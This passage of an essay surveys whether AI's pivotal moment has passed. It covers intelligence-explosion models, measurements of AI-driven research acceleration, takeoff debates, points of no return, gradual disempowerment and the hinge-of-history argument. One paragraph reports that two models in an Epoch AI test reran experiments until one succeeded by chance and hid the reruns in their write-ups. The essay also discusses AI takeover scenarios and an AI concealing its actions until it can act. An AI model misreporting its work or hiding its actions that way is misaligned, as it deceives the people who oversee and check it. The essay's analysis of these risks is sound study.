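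The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, though. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about twenty times. That gives an r of roughly 5, well above the threshold for an explosion. Chip research became much harder, but progress would still have exploded if chips had done the research. AI software may behave differently, and Eth and Davidson found only that its r might be high enough, but diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

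Thorstad's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that intelligence may not improve exponentially even if software or hardware does. Computers became millions of times faster over several decades, while their chess ratings rose roughly linearly. One reply is that every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it grew steadily or explosively depends on the scale. Thorstad could fairly answer that "a thousand times more intelligent" then has no clear meaning either.

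So we can use the model to predict whether software would improve ever faster, but not how much power over the world each improvement would bring. If progress sped up tenfold and then stopped at a physical limit, it might not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, but it might still give one company a decisive lead.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Good and Bostrom had to argue from first principles, but researchers can now measure some of the self-improvement loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, with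 a doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

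METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models very effectively on such tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in test scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can also check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research may be more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

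In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the jobs that involved writing code to run finished models.

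These numbers look much less impressive than a 27-hour horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at the stricter standard of 80% success and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. They measure different work, since a test comes with clear instructions and a definite answer, while a real task may depend on something a colleague said last week. Naam's comparison is good evidence that an hour of benchmark work is not equivalent to an hour of office work, and it weakens forecasts that treat them as the same. But success on OpenAI's own tasks also doubled in seven months.

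In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could have an original idea and carry it through. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips and asked each to invent a better way to train AI. It compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After adjusting for its longer running time, GPT-5.6 Sol's version achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the model seems to have done this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

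Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one came out well by chance, and had hidden or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Research assistants who do this create work for whoever checks them. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, although they already had information about it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. This is a single task, however, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve at it quickly.

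METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of the loop. It estimates from internal data that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

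In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson examined each part of the loop, which helps show what the estimate, if right, implies about r and a. Better AI supplied much more research labour than he had expected, and this sped up research even though growth in computing power had not accelerated, so a is not close to zero. But chips could still become a bottleneck later, and he only slightly raised his estimate of how much progress each unit of research brings. He thought an explosion had become more likely and "still could go either way". Without one, he added, full automation would still make AI progress two or three times faster.

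Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that by METR's figure, the real acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

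The forecasters changed their minds suddenly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, the group's most bullish member gave only even odds of such a researcher before 2029. The update rests mainly on a single estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide margin of error. The forecasters may well be right, but their dates could become later again just as fast if the next estimate is lower.

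### Would the economy change first?

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both expect superintelligence to be decisive, but they disagree about what the years before it will look like. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

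He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any powerful machine will exist first. Companies want AI to be useful, so someone will sell the worse version, and it will transform the economy. By the time superintelligence arrives, the world will already be strange, and people will have seen plenty of warnings.

In a 2021 dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to continue at around 5% a year until the day everybody died. He argued that an earlier machine may contain 95% of a later one's technology and have almost none of its effect. For example, an hour before the pile in Chicago became the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, it was nearly critical but still useless. Laws and habits also hold back weaker AI. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time when testing and approval take months. A dangerous AI might also have reason to hide. If it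 could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, it would wait to act until it could conceal everything.

Much of the exchange was about why humans build reactors and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar, do not. The comparison suggests that a small change in design can greatly increase ability. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers work on usefulness directly and should improve it more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the only relevant example without replacing it.

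Language models have so far improved through many useful versions, as Christiano expected, but world output has not noticeably accelerated. Neither of them has been proved wrong, since each could say that the important part has yet to begin.

If Christiano is right, the turning point will last for years, starting before any superintelligence exists, and economists will see a break in trend. A world economy still growing at 3% would then be a sign that it has not started. If Yudkowsky is right, the growth rate is not evidence either way. The cause might be a single training run that looked routine at the time, and there would be only one visible change. Waiting for economic evidence would then be an even worse mistake than it was with electric motors in 1900.

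Davidson took an intermediate position in a 2023 model that assumed gradual progress and some shortage of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI in the model still went from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in only about three years, and reached superintelligence within another year. Change on that schedule would be continuous, but most of it would happen within one election cycle.

### AI as normal technology

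The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single decisive event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will probably change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers can invent a method in months, but companies then have to turn it into reliable products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise around them, which takes decades. Their example was software for detecting sepsis that looked good to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

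Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the term "superintelligence" confuses intelligence with power. Humans already use tools to do things that no unaided brain could, and they will have AI as a tool too. On some important tasks, such as predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any machine could do far better than trained humans, because the limits come from the world rather than the brain. They argue that people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns.

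If they are right, people will keep making the important choices about AI for decades, in thousands of workplaces and legislatures, so it would make little sense to look for a last chance in 2017 or 2027.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is a poor reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready, without asking a hospital or a regulator. If METR is right about the doubling in speed at Anthropic, it took about a year. Yudkowsky's scenario even assumes slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an AI that improves quickly inside a laboratory still has to learn how the rest of the world works, often by trying things that take months. This would delay the development of a new drug much more than a cyberattack.

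Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control also assumes that people will choose to keep it. A company whose agents do research twice as fast as its staff loses time whenever the agents wait for approval, and it loses more as the agents get faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulation, liability and unreliable products to make companies careful anyway, as these pressures have with other dangerous technologies. But they mostly act on products that customers use, and a company can run an automated laboratory for months before it sells anything.

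## Can the chance to change the outcome end before the event itself?

A company that runs an automated laboratory in private could finish the decisive work before anyone outside knows it has started. Regulators might then lose their chance to intervene before any AI had harmed anyone. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that everyone who works on the risks of AI could end up in this position.

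Kokotajlo was writing for people who planned their careers around the date of an AI takeover, by which they usually meant the day when AIs would have firm political control of the world. He thought the more important date was the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That might come years before anyone uses a superhuman AGI, and years before the world economy doubles within four years, the warning sign Christiano expects.

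### Three ways to be too late

In Kokotajlo's first scenario, a company has built a superhuman AGI but keeps it cut off from the outside world, because nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Other groups are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another AGI with the wrong goals would be strong enough to oppose it. The released AGI's conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it any more.

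In the second scenario, many weak and narrow AIs, rather than a single powerful machine, have spread through the economy and are starting to speed it up. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and so many people are making money that a slowdown is politically impossible. Those who worry about AI wish they had done safety research or built a political movement when there was less opposition.

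In the third, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have ruined public reasoning. Politics has become so tribal that no government or AI company will take a warning seriously. The people giving warnings may also have become worse at seeking the truth or fallen out with one another.

Only the first scenario requires anything close to superintelligence. The second depends on lasting political opposition, but majorities can change quickly after an accident. The third is nearly the same as the argument for the late 2010s, and it too lacks direct evidence that governments have become worse at judging the risks of AI. Kokotajlo added that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that this might have begun years ago.

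In some forecasts, the chance to change the outcome ends years before the event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who expected human extinction to be 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. On those figures, people could live for a decade or more after losing any chance to prevent their extinction.

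The philosopher Toby Ord had already made a similar point about other threats in a March 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, the critical day would be the last one on which people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food. "We should focus on the time of action", Ord said. He dated the catastrophe itself to that day. In Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to it, so such a catastrophe could happen on a day when nobody dies.

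### Too late for whom?

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Zack M. Davis objected that a point of no return exists only relative to someone who might intervene and a means of doing so. Davis's example was a falling 1 kg ball, which gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. If the only tool is a net that holds up to 19.6 kg·m/s, the last chance comes 2 seconds after the ball starts to fall. With a net that holds up to 29.4 kg·m/s, it comes after 3 seconds.

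Asteroids are a similar case. One that is ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, and Ord was surprised to learn that no proposed deflection method would work on an asteroid 10 kilometres across. Those methods would fail however early people started, but people might still have years to store food. Similarly, a university researcher may be too late to affect how a company trains its next model when a legislature could still forbid the training.

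Davis also doubted that the chance would end on an identifiable day, arguing that someone pessimistic about AI should think humanity has already lost most of its chances in many small steps. On this view, it lost some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

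Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point of no return for a particular group, and that he counted only the influence the group still has. The group reaches that point when it loses most of its remaining influence, regardless of how much it had five years ago, so by this definition the point cannot be in the past.

This definition is sensible for choosing a career, because nobody can use influence that is already gone. But we can't use it to find out whether the pivotal moment has passed, because a group that had lost 99% of its influence would not yet have reached its point of no return. For that, we have to compare how much people could have changed the outcome at different dates.

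### How much an actor can still change

We can call this quantity *leverage*. An actor's leverage at time t is

leverage = P(good outcome with the best available action) − P(good outcome by default)

where P is a probability and the default is whatever happens if the actor carries on as usual. An action is available only if the actor could identify it and carry it out. Anyone with a keyboard could in principle type out the code of a perfectly safe superintelligence, and if that counted, leverage would never fall.

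The point of no return is then the time after which an actor's leverage stays below some threshold. The table gives invented figures for a national government and a small research group.

| Year | Default | With the government's best action | Government's leverage | With the group's best action | Group's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 64% | 4 points |
| 2024 | 58% | 80% | 22 points | 63% | 5 points |
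| 2026 | 55% | 73% | 18 points | 58% | 3 points |
| 2028 | 50% | 58% | 8 points | 51% | 1 point |
| 2030 | 48% | 49% | 1 point | 48% | 0 points |

If the threshold is 10 points, the government passes its point of no return between 2026 and 2028, and the group never has one because its leverage never reached 10 points. If the threshold is 2 points, the group passes its point of no return between 2026 and 2028, and the government passes its own about two years later. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about when it became too late if they use different thresholds.

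Leverage can also rise. The government can do more in 2024 than in 2022, perhaps because its officials understand AI better by then. Low leverage doesn't always mean disaster. In 2030 neither actor can change much, but the chance of a good outcome is still almost even. If the danger had gone away, everyone's leverage would also be close to zero, because there would be nothing left to prevent.

Ord's estimates fit the formula. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, from AI and every other cause, at one in six, but at one in three if people mostly carried on ignoring the risks. He told the Future of Life Institute that humanity could have a 99% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe if it made the right choices. That makes the default about 67% and humanity's leverage about 32 percentage points. Ord suggested to 80,000 Hours that the avoidable part of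 the risk might be the better headline figure. These estimates are personal judgements, and they describe the leverage humanity has if it acts together, which is more than any one government has and far more than most individuals have.

### Opportunities that close before superintelligence can help

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only preparation that matters is making sure it has the right goals. They reason that it could then solve our other problems better than we can, whereas with the wrong goals it would take over and make all other preparation useless.

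MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. It makes little sense to put much more effort into finding drugs by hand if AI will soon find them far faster, and they think most work on nanotechnology can wait too. But other opportunities will close before superintelligence can help.

Some chances to change the outcome involve setting precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect whether they build armies of drones later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that diplomats write now might still apply when AI makes it practical to exploit resources in space.

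Other opportunities close early because people and institutions are slow. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually serve for years. Whoever holds these jobs when superintelligence arrives will help decide what it is for, and voters and company boards may not be able to replace them in time.

Machine learning researchers have influence because AI companies need them and they can refuse to work for a reckless one. They would lose most of this influence once AI could do their research. If METR is right about how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, their chance to change the outcome may have started to shrink.

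Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. Both might prefer a guaranteed share of the world's resources, four-fifths for the United States and one-fifth for China, to the gamble of getting all or nothing. After the race, the winner would gain nothing by giving up its rival's share. But even an agreement made beforehand would have to bind a winner who had become stronger than everyone else, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

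Their argument against leaving everything to superintelligence is strongest when it concerns who holds power. A superintelligence that served everyone could help countries replace a bad space treaty. But if a small group had already used weaker AI to seize a government, superintelligence could help much less, because that group might control it too.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments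 need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

Governments that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when the dependence weakens. They need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. AI that could do nearly all work would weaken the dependence everywhere. The process might go like this:

1. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that let AI decide.
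2. Wages fall, so people have less to spend and the economy produces less for them.
3. Governments raise most of their money from AI companies and have less reason to educate or listen to citizens.
4. Automated police and armies can stop protests early, and no officer is there to refuse an order.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Meanwhile, GDP may keep rising, so the country looks prosperous.

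Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 40% chance that humanity would give up control of the Earth in this gradual way between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. They do not say when the process they describe would become irreversible, and they list its tipping points among the open research questions. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping it but think people can still intervene. The steady share of income going to workers suggests that the economic part of the process had hardly begun when they wrote in January 2025.

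*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for how long humans could keep what they need alongside AI with unlimited wants:

AI's dependence on humans + cost to AI of a conflict > share of resources humans need

Suppose humans need 10% of economic output. If AI systems would lose 20% of output without human workers and another 5% in a conflict, they have good reason to leave humans their share. Once robots have replaced most workers, the loss from doing without human workers might fall to 3%. The total loss would then be 8%, which is less than the 10% humans need and so too little to protect them.

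The condition matters less if AI's demand for resources is limited, since growth would then make it easy to support humans. Laws could also protect people, but only while AI lost more than it gained by breaking them, or while someone was still strong enough to enforce them. Some very unequal partnerships also last in nature, such as those between humans and domesticated animals, though humans would be in the animals' position in a partnership with AI.

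The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, with each loss of human influence leading to the next and no serious opposition on the way to catastrophe. Past technologies have provoked movements, countermovements and political conflict, which changed how those technologies developed. Jedlička expects something similar with AI, perhaps before it is very advanced, because people will react to what they think is coming. He calls the break in society that this reaction would cause a *social singularity*.

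Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise, but argued that companies would use their power to weaken the opposition and that any country that held back would fall behind the others. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a good ending, since a backlash could lead to war or harsher surveillance.

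The effect of a backlash depends heavily on when it happens. A general strike in 2026 would stop hospitals, power stations and AI companies. If AI could run all of these, the same strike would achieve almost nothing, however many people joined it. If people resist only after most of them have lost their jobs, Jedlička could be right that they will resist, and Kulveit and colleagues could be right that they will lose.

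AI systems loyal to individual users might also warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because each system could serve its user well while companies and countries kept competing. Two countries in an arms race may both have excellent advisers and still be unable to trust each other. Whether better advice makes agreements between rivals easier to reach is an open question, and the case for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on the answer.

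### Acting when it may be too late

Nobody knows exactly how much leverage they have left, so people can give up while they could still change the outcome, or keep trying after their chance has gone.

A campaign for safety laws can be well worth running even if it is probably too late. Suppose the campaign would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point if there is still time, but the chance of that is only 20%. On average, the campaign reduces the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 16 million lives, without counting anyone born later. If the campaigners are too late, they lose their money and a few years of work.

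MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case for preparing under uncertainty. Much of the preparation they recommend would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, and someone who waits for proof of an intelligence explosion will be too late. They compare waiting to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. The argument works well for training officials or drafting rules in advance, but less well for a long halt to AI research, which would be a very harmful mistake if the danger was not real because it could delay new medicines for years.

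Acting as if there were plenty of time is a mistake too, because it makes slow plans look better than they are. Imagine a researcher who can choose between two plans, with invented effects on the chance of a good outcome:

| Plan | Time needed | Effect if finished in time | Chance of finishing in time | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for a senior government post | 6 years | 0.010 points | 20% | 0.0020 points |
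| Join an existing safety project | 1 year | 0.003 points | 90% | 0.0027 points |

The quicker plan is the better choice, even though the slower one would do over three times as much good if it succeeded. The slower plan would be better if the chance of having six years rose to 40%. Kokotajlo's argument matters most for decisions like this one, because the researcher needs to know when influence will run out rather than when an AI will take power.

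Someone who is sure that one plan has come too late may still have others. People who can't deflect an asteroid, for example, can still store food. Similarly, if public debate about AI is beyond repair, as in Kokotajlo's third scenario, it may be too late to persuade voters but still possible to persuade a few officials.

Believing that it is too late can also make it true. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The same can happen to a political campaign. Suppose a law on AI needs 1,000 campaigners to pass, and 1,200 people are willing to campaign. If 300 of them decide that the cause is hopeless and drop out, only 900 remain, so the law fails and the 300 seem to have been right.

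## How unlikely is it that the most influential time is now, or has just passed?

People disagree about whether it is too late to change how AI will affect the world, but both sides mostly agree that the most important moment in history is close to the present. Derek Parfit came to a similar view without relying on AI. In 1984 he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he called the present the hinge of history, arguing that technology was changing the world faster than ever and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their descendants. He thought that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that there now seemed to be no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so this might be the critical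 period in the history of the universe.

Parfit offered almost no argument for his remark, which MacAskill restated as the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. MacAskill examined it because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so only exceptional opportunities would justify spending it today. He thought the claim was probably false, and gave two arguments, one from base rates and one from the growth of knowledge.

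### The base-rate argument

Scotland has 5.4 million people. If all you know about someone is that they live there, the chance that they are one of the country's 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to everyone who will ever live. He uses the *self-sampling assumption*, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the whole population until you have further evidence.

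That population could be enormous. If humans settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each star as on Earth, a trillion trillion people (10²⁴) would still be to come. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be 10⁶ / 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. This is roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be one in 100 million.

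A tiny starting probability doesn't always make a claim hard to believe. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who sees the cards laid out is right to believe that order came up. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, it is much more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result *fishy* because another explanation, which is not wildly improbable, would make it unsurprising. When people conclude that they live at the most influential time in history, the other explanation is that they have reasoned badly.

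People often reason badly because current events are much more vivid to them than those of the past or future. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states of China, calling this "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He warned that if the king delayed, the other lords would form an alliance that nobody could ever defeat. Qin did unify China, with effects that lasted for two thousand years, so Li Si was right that the opportunity was large. But he could not compare it with later events such as the invention of printing or the atomic bomb. MacAskill also admits that he has a motive to overstate the risk of extinction, because he wants the world to take it more seriously.

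MacAskill measured the evidence needed using the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive, and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance provides a factor of about 3. The arguments about superintelligence are informal and concern events that have not happened. MacAskill saw no reason to give them a much larger Bayes factor than one such trial, let alone one three million times larger.

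Fishiness also puts a ceiling on the Bayes factor. Treat the fact that a careful person has concluded "this is the hinge of history" as a piece of evidence. Its strength is

Bayes factor = P(they conclude it, if it is true) / P(they conclude it, if it is false)

The top of the fraction cannot be more than 1. If careful people wrongly reach this conclusion just 1% of the time, the factor is at most 100, which raises a chance of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million.

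Donors cannot send money a million years ahead, so they might compare themselves only with people of the next thousand years. If 100 billion people live in that time, the starting chance is 1 in 100,000, and a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 1 in 10. MacAskill accepted that this narrower claim is much more plausible, but still thought it unlikely that the millennium's best opportunities would fall in our lifetimes.

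### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill argues that a philanthropist in 1600 would have done better to pass their money on to us. Educated Europeans then believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and they probably accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. They could have done nothing about asteroids or supervolcanoes. He thinks a philanthropist in 1970 would also have done better to pass the money on, though this is less clear. Scientists did not work out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and in 1970 there was little anyone could do about the risks of AI.

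If influence has grown because knowledge and opportunities have grown, and both continue to grow, people a century from now should be more influential than we are. Much is still unknown, such as how well civilisation would recover from a disaster that killed most people, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

MacAskill did not think people should wait forever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to affect. A larger problem with waiting is that knowledge is useful only while people can still act on it. If a superintelligence locks in one set of values in 2035, the wiser people of 2135 may understand what went wrong but be unable to change it. The past is a poor guide to this risk because nothing that happened between 1600 and 2020 permanently stopped later people from shaping the future.

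MacAskill also accepted that our time is unusual in ways that could make it more influential. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach them all, and one person can communicate with almost anyone else. Economic growth is also exceptionally fast. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for the next 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must eventually slow. While growth is this fast, people invent technologies quickly, including any that might decide the future. MacAskill concluded that influence could easily peak at some point in the next few millennia, but he saw no strong reason to expect the peak today rather than in 2300.

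### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) argued that the base-rate argument is about a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and has astronomically many descendants. On that reading, anyone who learned that the claim was true could stop worrying about extinction.

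Mogensen's remedy is to treat the size of the future population as unknown. Let N be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, in millions. For any particular N, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N. It is tempting to work out the average, or *expected*, population E(N) and then take 1/E(N). But the correct method is to work out the chance for each possible population and average those:

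P = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The two results can differ greatly if the future might be short. Mogensen uses the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The table adds a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people, which is MacAskill's figure.

| Future | Probability | N, in millions | Chance of being in the top million | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
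| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| A trillion trillion people | 90% | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

E(N) is 9 × 10¹⁷, so 1/E(N) is still about one in a million trillion. E(1/N) is about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Almost all of E(1/N) comes from the possibility that nobody comes after us.

A chance of 1 in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But this is the chance that an individual is the most influential, while the debate about AI concerns periods. If there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of those that remain, because it may be the only one. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the last generation would count as the most influential even if it could have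 done nothing to save itself.

The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Mogensen chose as an example, not an estimate. With a 0.1% chance that we are the last generation, the answer falls to about 1 in 7.7 million. Working out the starting probability therefore requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, as well as head counts, and that estimate has to come from evidence about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

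Mogensen also noticed a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. The argument from growing knowledge implies that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, at least 100 billion people. Someone who reasons as if they were a randomly chosen human should find that suspicious too.

### Spending and investing

Mogensen also objected to the argument from growing knowledge. People in 1600 shaped the people of 1700, who in turn shaped later generations, so it is odd to say that we have more influence than people in 1600 had. MacAskill's measure avoids this objection because it leaves out whatever people achieve by investing, which for him includes spending time recruiting other altruists.

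The line between direct spending and investing is hard to draw consistently. MacAskill says that someone in 1600 might have had real influence by changing a church's values, and he seems to treat this as direct spending. Mogensen asks why changing people's values should count as spending when recruiting altruists counts as investing. If we take the natural view that investing means acting now for the sake of a distant benefit, then all work on the long-run future is investing, and anyone who cares mainly about that future has no choice to make between the two.

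A rising trend in influence also isn't enough to justify investing money instead of spending it. Suppose a unit of money did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether a person spent or invested it, and does 10 units today either way. Influence has grown tenfold, but a donor still has no reason to prefer investing.

The same difficulty arises with AI. Someone who trained safety researchers in 2018 was arguably investing, because they would do most of their work later. On MacAskill's definition, training them might not make 2018 any more influential, even if their work proved decisive in 2027.

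### Being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the base-rate argument puts the surprise in the wrong place. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, it is already astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion or so, however much or little influence we have. Suppose, to see how much this explains, that the million most influential people all live early. Then

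P(early) × P(top million, if early) = (10¹¹ / 10²⁴) × (10⁶ / 10¹¹) = 10⁻¹³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁸

This equals MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion, but thirteen of its eighteen orders of magnitude come from our being early. We can see that we are early, since humans have settled only one planet. Given that, the remaining chance is 1 in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that influential people live early. Shlegeris found this plausible even before considering any evidence about AI, because a small population on one planet can die out, while no single disaster can kill everyone once people live in settlements too far apart to reach one another. He admitted that being so early is still strange, but he thought this should make people doubt that the future will be so large, or even suspect that they live in a simulation, more than it should make them doubt that early people have influence.

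Toby Ord suggested giving people born earlier a higher starting probability of being the most influential. MacAskill objected that we would then have concluded that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. Someone who thinks the pivotal moment has passed could accept that conclusion, but Ord's approach favours the first few thousand humans over recent people such as Facebook's engineers in 2017.

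Holden Karnofsky was sceptical for years of claims that this century could determine the future of the galaxy, mainly because they seemed too "wild". *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that the alternatives are wild too. Someone who expects humans to need another 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy still believes that we are among its earliest intelligent beings. Someone who expects humans never to do so has to be confident that something will stop every future attempt. If every view is wild, wildness is a poor reason to reject just one of them. But the period that Karnofsky shows to be special could last 100,000 years, and his argument gives no reason to single out one decade of it.

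### What MacAskill has said since

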